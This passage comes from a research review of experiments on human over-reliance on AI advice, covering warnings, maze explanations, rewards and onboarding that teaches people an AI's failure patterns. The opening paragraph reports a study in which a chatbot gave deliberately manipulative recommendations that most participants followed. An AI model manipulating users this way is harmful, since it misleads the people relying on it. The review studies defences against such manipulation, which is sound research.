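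Without the program, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A plain warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. Briefing people about manipulation before the conversation did not significantly reduce compliance, whether or not they had to write a response. With about 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to establish that writing a response did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

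The plain warning also worked without making people noticeably better at identifying manipulation themselves. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. When the warning appeared, they may have become warier without working out what was wrong. If so, they would depend on the program to keep warning them. The compliance figures also do not show whether participants turned down more of the chatbot's good suggestions.

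Forcing has also failed outside conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition. Results are often mixed for other remedies too. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

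Some designers now try to keep users aware of their own reasoning without blocking the AI's advice. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an AI that comments on a person's reasons for an investment decision instead of recommending one, and found that it fitted better into people's decision-making. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, made an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. The four people who tried it became more aware of what they had borrowed. This is useful, but writers still have to judge whether the borrowed text is right.

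Even when forcing works, its effect may last only while it is in place. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested it within single sessions. The meal-planning experiment didn't test participants afterwards without the wait or the button, so nobody knows whether they had formed a habit of checking the advice. In a later experiment on exercise recommendations, described below, Buçinca's group studied what people learn from AI advice.

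## Making explanations easier to check: the maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tried to make advice easier to check, whereas cognitive forcing makes it slower or harder to accept advice without thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that over-reliance is not an unavoidable result of cognitive bias. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often unconsciously, and accept the advice when checking isn't worth it. On this view, explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

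### Checking as a choice

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, write a similar choice as a formula. Slightly rearranged, it says that checking is worthwhile when

(P_check − P_AI) × S > E

P_check is the person's chance of being right after checking, and P_AI is the AI's chance of being right. S is the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, and E is the effort of checking, in the same units.

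Suppose an AI finds the way out of a maze 80% of the time, and a person who checks its answers is right 95% of the time. If a right answer earns 10 cents, checking adds an average of 1.5 cents (15% of 10 cents). The effort costs below are invented.

| Situation | Average gain from checking | Effort of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, 10-cent bonus | 1.5 cents | 4 cents | Accept the advice |
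| Large maze with the AI's path drawn on it, 10-cent bonus | 1.5 cents | 1 cent | Check |
| Large maze, 50-cent bonus | 7.5 cents | 4 cents | Check |
| Small maze, 10-cent bonus | 1.5 cents | 0.5 cents | Check |

Drawing the path changes the decision in the large maze. It would make no difference in the small one, which people would check anyway.

A fully informed person can therefore accept advice that they could have improved on. This may be sensible for them but bad for whoever the mistake harms, such as a patient. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change people's rewards, not to train them or improve explanations. The formula doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a better explanation or a lesson in how to check quickly could lower E.

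### The five experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 people online and showed them mazes with four possible exits, only one of which led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path always ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake. They then had to find the right exit themselves. Participants practised with feedback before the test but got no feedback during it.

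The first experiment varied task difficulty. Half of the 340 participants saw only suggestions, and the other half also saw the path. Within each half, some worked on small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares) and others on large ones (50 by 50). Without the path, people over-relied much more on medium mazes than on small ones. The path clearly reduced over-reliance only on the large mazes.

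The table gives the main estimates from this experiment and two later ones. A positive number means less over-reliance, and an interval that includes zero means the experiment did not establish a difference.

| Comparison | Maze | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no explanation | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path or no explanation | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
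| Highlighted path or no explanation | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path or written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path or written directions | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 50-cent or 1-cent bonus | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Highlighted path or no explanation, with bonuses | Large | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These are estimates from a statistical model, not percentages. They appear to be in log-odds. If so, someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions on large mazes without the path would accept about 15% with it.

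Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the path would make no difference on small mazes and would help on medium ones. They count the small-maze prediction as confirmed, but the interval includes an effect as big as the one on large mazes. The medium-maze prediction failed, perhaps because those mazes were still too easy.

People who saw the path on large mazes also chose the right exit more often overall, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. The path seems to have helped people tell good suggestions from bad, rather than just making them more suspicious. Four in five suggestions were right, so rejecting more of them indiscriminately would probably have lowered accuracy.

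The second experiment made the explanation harder to use. The researchers wrote the AI's route beside the maze as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and showed it to 170 new people. They compared this group with the 170 people from the first experiment who had seen the highlighted path. People over-relied more with the written directions than with the highlighted path. If the mere presence of an explanation made an AI seem competent, the directions should have increased over-reliance compared with no explanation, but they had no detectable effect. The comparison between the two groups is weaker because the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning people to them at random.

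A third, exploratory experiment tested two ways to make mistakes obvious on large mazes. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it continued beyond the wall in blue. The researchers compared both groups with 255 people from the earlier experiments. The participants who saw the blue line rejected every wrong suggestion, about three each or 45 in total. But the colour change gives the answer away, and an AI that could detect where its path crossed a wall could have looked for another path.

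The fourth experiment varied payment. Everyone in the earlier experiments had received a flat $4, regardless of accuracy. Here, 114 people did large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less when the bonus was higher, but the highlighted path reduced over-reliance more than the higher bonus did. The paper does not report whether the higher bonus also led people to reject more of the AI's right suggestions.

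The last experiment measured how much pay 76 people would give up to see an explanation. They could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or see the explanation too and earn less, starting at 50 credits. The lower offer was meant to fall each time someone chose the explanation and rise each time they declined it, until they valued the two options about equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits (just under 2 cents) more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

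The exact amounts are doubtful, because the updating rule printed in the paper would sometimes raise the offer after someone had accepted it. The link to over-reliance is also indirect. People valued the path more on medium mazes than on small ones, but in the first experiment the path had not clearly reduced over-reliance for either size.

### A task that suits the theory

A line through a wall is an unusually clear sign of error, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are seldom so complete or accurate. They chose the maze task after abandoning a reading task. In two earlier studies, participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, with the answer highlighted for some of them. The researchers stopped early because the expected effects did not seem large. They suspect that the longer text was no harder, since many participants said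 they had skimmed it for keywords.

That is plausible, but it points to a weakness in the effort account. Whenever an explanation fails to reduce over-reliance, someone can say that it didn't save enough effort. Researchers can test the account only if they measure effort separately from over-reliance. The pricing experiment begins to do this.

### When explanations increased over-reliance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so they could not easily improve their scores by copying it. All participants with the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short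 written argument for the logic questions.

No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with confidence alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the same explanations made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but 5% more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews for themselves, so participants learned to rely on it less.

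Vasconcelos and colleagues think effort could account for these results. In their view, the reviews were too easy for an explanation to save any work, while the arguments about logic were too hard to check. Bansal and colleagues had suspected something similar about the logic questions. In Bansal's study, only 2% of participants said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

The content of the explanations probably mattered too. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, right or wrong, in the same tone. An argument for a wrong answer could therefore be quick to read and still contain no sign of the error, whereas a line drawn through a maze wall is a visible mistake.

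But if an explanation saves no effort, over-reliance should stay the same, and in two of the three tasks it seems to have risen. The formula can still fit this increase, because people have to act on their own estimate of the AI's accuracy. A persuasive explanation raises that estimate and makes checking seem less worthwhile. But then the cause is a mistaken belief, which is much closer to the bias account than to the idea that people are saving effort.

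*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) also found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance errors and sometimes increased them. The study tested several kinds of explanation in a board game and a simulated radiology task. People with explanations finished faster and were often more accurate, but did not find the work less demanding. If they saved the time on checking, the effort account does not easily explain why over-reliance did not fall. The result fits that account better if they accepted the advice sooner, which would also improve accuracy whenever most of the advice was right.

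*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tries to reconcile the conflicting experiments. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached it is not enough. They compare mazes to a class of computing problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Highlighting the words in a review that influenced the AI doesn't make its answer quick to check, because knowing which words those were doesn't settle whether the answer was right.

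Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of them, including the mazes. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not clearly produce that outcome in any of the other 24. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Both had also worked on the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, so their assessment of those experiments is not independent.

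Studies of medical images partly test whether explanations that are easier to check reduce over-reliance, because a picture showing where the AI found something may be easier to check than a paragraph. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays, found that written explanations led to significant over-reliance and that adding a map of the image areas that influenced the AI reduced it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases with ordinary AI assistance and still followed it in 32 of 180 with such maps. Vered and colleagues' radiology results show that explanations do not always help with images.

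### Paying people to be right

If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, changing the rewards should help. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who classified distorted images. One group earned a fixed amount for each right answer. Another earned less for a right answer but got a bonus for reaching it without using the AI's advice. A third could earn that bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. Limiting the bonus to those images reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Offering it on every image led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy, since it encouraged them to ignore good advice as well as bad.

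A newer set of experiments added the option of giving no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first two experiments, which had no bonuses, people gave no answer 36% and 44% of the time without AI, and 6% and 3% of the time when they could ask it.

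The next three experiments added rewards for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer. In the first of these experiments, people also rated their confidence. In the second, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. In the third, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | No AI, no reward | No AI, reward | AI, no reward | AI, reward |
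|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld, confidence ratings (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Withheld, reminders (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Withheld, automatic advice (853 people) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, confidence ratings | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, reminders | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, automatic advice | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

With rewards, people asked for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 in the experiment with reminders) and gave more right answers. This supports the idea that people rely less on AI when mistakes have consequences for them. But rewards did not come close to restoring people's willingness to withhold an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that rewards would increase withholding less when AI was available, but where rewards did increase it, the increases were similar with and without AI.

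Effort alone cannot explain why people answered so often, because writing "I don't know" takes almost no effort. Under the payment rule, answering pays more on average than withholding only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with confidence ratings, people who had both AI and rewards would have lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for those without AI. But their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, so answering made sense given what they believed. That confidence was too high for these questions, although it may have been reasonable for people who had usually found chatbots reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether AI advice reduces withholding as much when it is usually right.

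The experiments also cannot show whether rewards made people more discerning. Almost all the advice was wrong, so relying on it less improved accuracy, even if people were just warier of AI in general. Some may have searched for the answers online, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

### What each account leaves over

The effort account explains well why people over-rely on AI more when tasks are harder, why a highlighted path helps when written directions don't, and why the size of a bonus matters, which it should not if following advice were purely automatic. It explains less well why some explanations increase acceptance of wrong advice, and why people answer when withholding an answer would be easier and safer.

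The bias account explains those cases better, because it allows that a fluent answer or a plausible argument can persuade people who don't examine it. It also fits the Berlin students who opened every reading needed to disprove a false diagnosis and still followed the diagnosis. A defender of the effort account could reply that opening a reading takes little effort, and that these students avoided the harder work of thinking about it. That may be true, but if effort includes every lapse of attention, the two accounts become hard to tell apart.

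People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy explain much of the disagreement. The maze participants had practised with feedback and seen the AI make mistakes, so they had a reason to check its answers and mainly needed an easy way to do it. The film participants had no such practice, and most apparently saw little need to doubt the answer. A larger bonus gives people a stronger motive to avoid errors but doesn't help them identify which questions the AI is likely to get wrong.

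## Teaching people where an AI fails: onboarding experiments

Onboarding tries to give people that knowledge by teaching them an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. Much of it deals with failure patterns, which are describable kinds of task on which the AI errs unusually often, such as questions that involve converting units. The Berlin students learned to expect a failure by encountering one in practice, but a lesson in words can cover failures the learner has never encountered, provided someone has found the pattern and can describe it.

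Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, were early advocates of tutorials that teach people the patterns a model has learned. They knew of no experiment in which explanations had made people more accurate except by making them defer more to a model that outperformed them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Hussein Mozannar, then developed onboarding over several years.

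### Choosing the examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that people generalise from remembered examples to similar cases. Under this assumption, a learner who sees an AI wrongly answer a question about a jazz singer will remember the mistake when asked about a pop singer, and will answer without the AI. A question about football won't remind the learner of the mistake, so they will do whatever they would have done before the training.

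This is a nearest-neighbour model, in which people treat a new case like the similar cases they remember. Each teaching example zᵢ carries a lesson, either "use the AI" or "answer yourself", and a threshold γᵢ for how similar a new case must be before the lesson applies. With K as the measure of similarity, the learner handles a new case z as follows:

- The relevant examples are those for which K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ.
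- If there are any, they vote on whether to use the AI, and more similar examples count for more.
- If there are none, the learner follows their earlier habit.

A threshold that is too low makes the lesson too broad. The learner might conclude that the AI is bad at questions about people, when it is bad only at questions about musicians.

The next problem is choosing which examples to teach. For each question, the right lesson depends on whether the person or the AI is more likely to answer it correctly. A pool of 1,000 questions contains more than 10²¹ different sets of nine, too many to compare, so Mozannar and colleagues use a greedy procedure that picks examples one at a time. For each possible pair of example and threshold, it calculates how many errors the imagined learner would still make. It keeps the pair that leaves the fewest, then repeats the search for the next example.

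If all the questions close to each example call for the same lesson, the greedy procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction in errors. For example, if an untaught learner makes 40 errors and the best set of examples would cut that to 20, the greedy set leaves at most 27. The guarantee holds only for learners who behave as the model assumes. One simulated learner improved from 91.0% to 96.3% on an image task after four examples, but real people did not learn as reliably.

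### Half of the learners found the pattern

The researchers recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI was simulated and had an unusually simple weakness. Of the 11 topics, it was always right on some and always wrong on the others.

Fifty people worked through nine teaching examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw the pattern's most typical words and two related questions that marked its edge, then wrote a rule about when to use the AI. Another 50 studied examples chosen with LIME, an older method for explaining AI decisions. The last 50 had no teaching.

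Of the 50 people taught with the new method, 25 wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. The others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. A 50% success rate is modest for an AI designed to have weaknesses that are easy to describe.

Everyone then answered 15 questions, seven of which the AI got right. For each, they could write their own answer or press a button to use the AI's. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the final answers matched the correct ones.

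| | New method | LIME examples | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

The overall score was about the same with the new method as with no teaching. This comparison is unfair to the new method because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before pressing the button. Untaught people may also have pressed it to save effort when they agreed with the AI, which would raise their score on the questions where they pressed it and lower it on the rest. The LIME group is a better comparison, since neither taught group saw the AI's answers. People taught with the new method did significantly better than the LIME group on the questions they answered themselves.

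They were hardly better than chance at choosing which questions to leave to the AI. Choosing at random would have scored 46.7 on average. Even the people who wrote accurate rules scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, although their rules were on the screen throughout the test. If they had followed those rules on the topics they had studied, their score on the questions they left to the AI in those topics would have been nearly perfect.

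People who wrote accurate rules scored higher overall than people who wrote inaccurate ones (62.8 against 53.5). This difference does not prove that learning the rule improved their decisions, because careful readers are likely both to write better rules and to answer more questions correctly.

### Finding and describing failure patterns automatically

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the rules instead of the learner. The method, called IntegrAI, looks for groups of cases, or regions, where people should change how much they rely on the AI. It needs to know the correct answer to each case, how people answer alone and when they would use the AI without training. It then works in four steps:

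1. A neural network converts each image or question into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together.
2. An algorithm looks for a region where a single instruction, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would correct as many of people's current mistakes as possible. It can limit the region's size and require most cases inside it to call for the same instruction.
3. The algorithm adds further regions one at a time, as long as each corrects enough additional mistakes.
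4. A language model receives 15 cases from inside a region and five from outside, and describes what sets the region apart. The program then finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and has the model revise the description.

Suppose that, on 100 night-time images, people working alone get 80 right and the AI gets 60 right. If people use the AI's answer for a random half of the images, they will get about 70 right. Teaching them to ignore the AI at night would add about ten correct answers, so this region is worth teaching. If they already ignored the AI at night, the lesson would add none, however inaccurate the AI was.

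The counterexamples in the last step help add details that a description leaves out. For a group of images of empty highways at night, the first description did not mention that the roads were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when they were present. A busy city street served as a counterexample, and the final description specified an uncongested highway.

The onboarding began with a summary of the AI's accuracy. People then had one lesson per region, in which they tried a case, got feedback, and saw the region's description, the recommended action and more examples. Afterwards they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

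### A gain on traffic lights but not on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. One was to decide whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. The other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. Some people, with or without onboarding, saw a recommendation from IntegrAI to use or ignore the AI, shown beside each case. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

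| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI after onboarding | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI and recommendations, no onboarding | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI and recommendations after onboarding | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic-light task by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. People and the AI were almost equally accurate on this task, so just using the AI more or less often would have left accuracy close to 79%. The onboarded people must have become better at choosing when to use the AI or at spotting traffic lights in blurred images.

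It is unclear how much the descriptions contributed. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a rival method's regions, without the descriptions, and got 80.4% right. That was not significantly better than no onboarding, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that their own method did more than familiarise people with the task. But the gap between 82.6% and 80.4% could be due to chance. The descriptions were also vague. One covered city streets and highways in varying weather, with traffic and signs, which fits almost any road image. People may have learned more from the practice and the example images than from the descriptions.

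Onboarding made no detectable difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI did too much better than the participants for onboarding to help much. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included a statement that it could not answer the question, which may already have warned people about its mistakes.

### Were there failure patterns to teach?

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated three possible reasons why onboarding had failed on the exam questions: the language model's errors might not form patterns, the automated method might have missed the patterns, or accuracy might be the wrong measure of what people had learned.

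They judge whether a group of questions is worth teaching by two quantities:

- coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all of the AI's errors
- error ratio = the AI's errors in the group ÷ its right answers in the group

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The table gives both quantities for three invented groups.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
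| Unit conversions | 30 | 30 | 15% | 1.0 |
| All word problems | 130 | 370 | 65% | 0.35 |
| Roman numerals | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.0 |

A warning about unit conversions would be useful. Most of the AI's errors are on word problems, but it usually gets word problems right, so a warning about them would lead people to reject a lot of good advice. The AI is very bad at Roman numerals, but they come up too rarely to be worth a lesson.

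Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning that the AI gets at least one in three of a group's questions wrong. They grouped questions by labels that people had already assigned, such as exam subjects and school mathematics standards. GPT-3.5 reached the minimum in all five mathematics subjects and in two health subjects, which contained 36.7% of its health errors. Among 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2%.

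So there were patterns to teach, but they were of limited use. Someone who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would have no warning about the other 89% of its errors on those problems. And if every mathematics subject is a failure pattern, people learn only that they shouldn't use this AI for mathematics.

The researchers then checked whether automated methods could find these known patterns. A language model rated how well the closest description matched each pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings agreed well with a person's. The simplest method gave a language model all the questions the AI got wrong and asked what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.5, depending on the AI and the question set. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. Stringham and colleagues consider a description rated 4 detailed enough for teaching, whereas one rated 3 often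 omits something important. For example, IntegrAI's description of errors in abstract algebra mentioned only complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning. A method's score does not fall if it also describes patterns that do not exist.

Poor descriptions probably don't explain the 2023 result, however. The exam descriptions named clear topics, such as sociology, or psychology and neuroscience, but did not help. The traffic-light descriptions were much vaguer, yet onboarding improved accuracy on that task.

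### Learning to predict failures

Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to predict when the AI would fail, to test whether accuracy was the wrong measure. The participants read 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses from the 2023 descriptions, practised with feedback and went through the same 20 questions again.

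Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher after the teaching. The effect size was 0.88, which the researchers describe as large. It appears to measure the average improvement relative to how much improvements varied between people, so it can't be compared directly with effect sizes from experiments that compare separate groups.

Scores rose in nine subjects, stayed the same in one and fell in four. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of the subjects where scores changed most.

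| Questions | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions outside every taught pattern | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The lessons had described the AI as good at sociology, and people may have thought that this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on these questions 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. They made the opposite mistake on machine-learning questions, probably because the lessons had described the AI as bad at calculations. True statements about an AI can therefore cause over-reliance on some subjects and under-reliance on others if people apply them too widely.

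The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement could come from people reconsidering their answers. Reconsidering is unlikely to explain all of it, since almost all the subjects in which people improved were ones the lessons named. Because people answered the same questions both times, it is also unclear how well they would do on new ones.

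The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but many answers in a six-person pilot were careless or confused. Even after they rewrote the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. The students and their friends may have been more attentive than ordinary users and more eager for the teaching to succeed.

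The scoring is a more serious weakness. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the lessons, and the correct response to them was apparently "uncertain". People could not know this before the teaching, and they scored zero on these questions. Afterwards they scored 63% on them, which would add about 16 percentage points to the total score. Total scores rose by 20 points among people without graduate training in computer science and by 11 among those with it. If the totals include these five questions, most of the improvement may come from learning when to answer "uncertain".

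According to the paper's appendix, the correct options were also the ones that followed from the onboarding. The test may therefore measure how well people learned the rules more than how well they could predict GPT-3.5's mistakes.

### Why a correct prediction may not help

Stringham and colleagues point out that people can be right to distrust an AI and still not know the answer themselves. Mozannar's exam results suggest how much this matters. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI gets about 67 of 100 questions right and 33 wrong. Participants in that experiment got 52.8% right on their own, so if they ignored the AI on every question, they would get only about 53 right, fewer than if they accepted all its answers.

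If a person answers correctly with probability h, ignoring the AI on a whole group of questions helps only when

error ratio > (1 − h) / h

For these participants, the error ratio would have to be above about 0.89. The minimum of 0.5 suits only people who get more than two-thirds of the questions right without help. A failure pattern may be more useful as a reason to check the AI's answer, if people can do so quickly, as with the highlighted path in the maze experiments.

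In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested descriptions shown during the task, so people did not have to remember them. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. A simulated AI was 95% accurate on most items but only 40% or 20% accurate on items in two weak groups. Some people saw a note beside each item from a weak group, giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of item.

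People with AI and notes did significantly better than people without AI on the review and bird tasks, but they did not do significantly better overall than people with AI alone on any task. The notes helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell the two apart without AI but did worse when they saw its suggestions, and the notes prevented this drop in performance.

In the fake-review task, the notes did not improve people's accuracy on the reviews they described. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, and knowing that the AI was probably wrong did not tell them how to judge one. Because a review is either fake or genuine, people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer when a note listed its accuracy as 20%, but most seem not to have done this. Cabrera and colleagues attribute the overall gain on reviews mainly to people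 relying more on the AI when there was no note. This was sensible because the AI was usually right on those reviews, but it did not help people correct the AI's mistakes.

### When the AI changes

A lesson about one model's failures may not apply to the model that replaces it. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns and GPT-4o had one. Someone who switched to GPT-4o but still distrusted the AI on all five kinds of problem would reject good advice on at least four of them. People also do not always choose when to switch. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 between two of its experiments because OpenAI had deprecated the older model.

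Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each new version of an AI. Someone then has to test each version for weaknesses, and users have to forget the old lessons and learn new ones. IntegrAI would also need new data on when people rely on the AI, because their habits may have changed. More accurate models may have few groups of questions with a high error ratio. Teaching groups with a lower ratio would warn people about more errors but also make them doubt more right answers.

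People may need less teaching about individual models if they can recognise questions that are hard for any model. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts considered easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. This suggests that experts can partly anticipate where current models will fail. The study did not test whether knowing this helps people decide when to accept a model's answer. Another approach is to have people look for a model's weaknesses themselves, as in the debugging exercise described next.

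## Correcting people's view of themselves and of the AI: a tutorial and a debugging exercise

Someone deciding whether to take an AI's advice has to guess how likely the AI is to be right and how likely they are to be right without it. Onboarding mostly tries to improve the first guess. Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju, computer scientists at Delft University of Technology, tried to improve both in two linked experiments. The first experiment used a tutorial to correct people's view of their own ability. The second had people "debug" an AI to correct their view of the system.

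### The illusion of competence

People who do badly at a task often overestimate how well they did, perhaps because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. Psychologists call this the Dunning-Kruger effect. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) reasoned that people who overestimate themselves in this way would reject advice from an AI that was better at the task than they were.

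The researchers gave 249 online participants multiple-choice logic questions. In one, a physician notes that doctors in her country prescribe ulcer medicine less often than doctors in two similar countries, and concludes that her country has fewer ulcers. Participants had to pick the statement that would most strengthen her argument. The correct answer was that ulcer patients are equally likely to get a prescription in all three countries. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's choice, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the AI's advice right on four of the six questions.

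After each batch of six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The self-assessment score is this estimate minus the actual number, so a person who estimated five and got three right scored +2. In the first batch, 101 people overrated themselves. The table shows the average results for that batch, using the two ratios introduced at the start.

| | Overrated themselves | Accurate | Underrated themselves |
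|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 45% | 61% | 72% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Relative self-reliance | 27% | 41% | 67% |

When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people who overrated themselves took the AI's advice less than half as often as people who judged themselves accurately. He et al. conclude that overrating oneself leads to under-reliance on the AI.

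The last row is hard to accept as it stands, because it implies that people who overrated themselves gave up 73% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, although they switched in only 32% of all disagreements. Each batch contained only two pieces of wrong advice, so many people probably had no right answer to give up. If the researchers scored those people as zero, the ratio would be too low, especially for people who got few answers right.

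Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the self-assessment score depends on final answers, which depend on how people used the advice. Suppose two people each start with three right answers and estimate that they finished with four. One takes good advice twice and finishes with five, while the other rejects it and stays at three. The first counts as underrating themselves and the second as overrating themselves, although both gave the same estimate. Rejecting good advice can therefore put someone in the overrating group, whatever they thought of themselves beforehand. Asking people to rate their unaided answers would have avoided this.

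### What the tutorial changed

Between the two batches, everyone answered four more questions. For half of the participants, these formed a tutorial in which they saw the correct answer beside their own and the AI's after each question. If they had got it wrong, they also read why the correct answer was right and why theirs was not. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand. The other half answered the same questions without feedback.

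He and colleagues then compared the first and second batches for the 87 people who had taken the tutorial and misjudged their first score.

| | Overrated: before | Overrated: after | Underrated: before | Underrated: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
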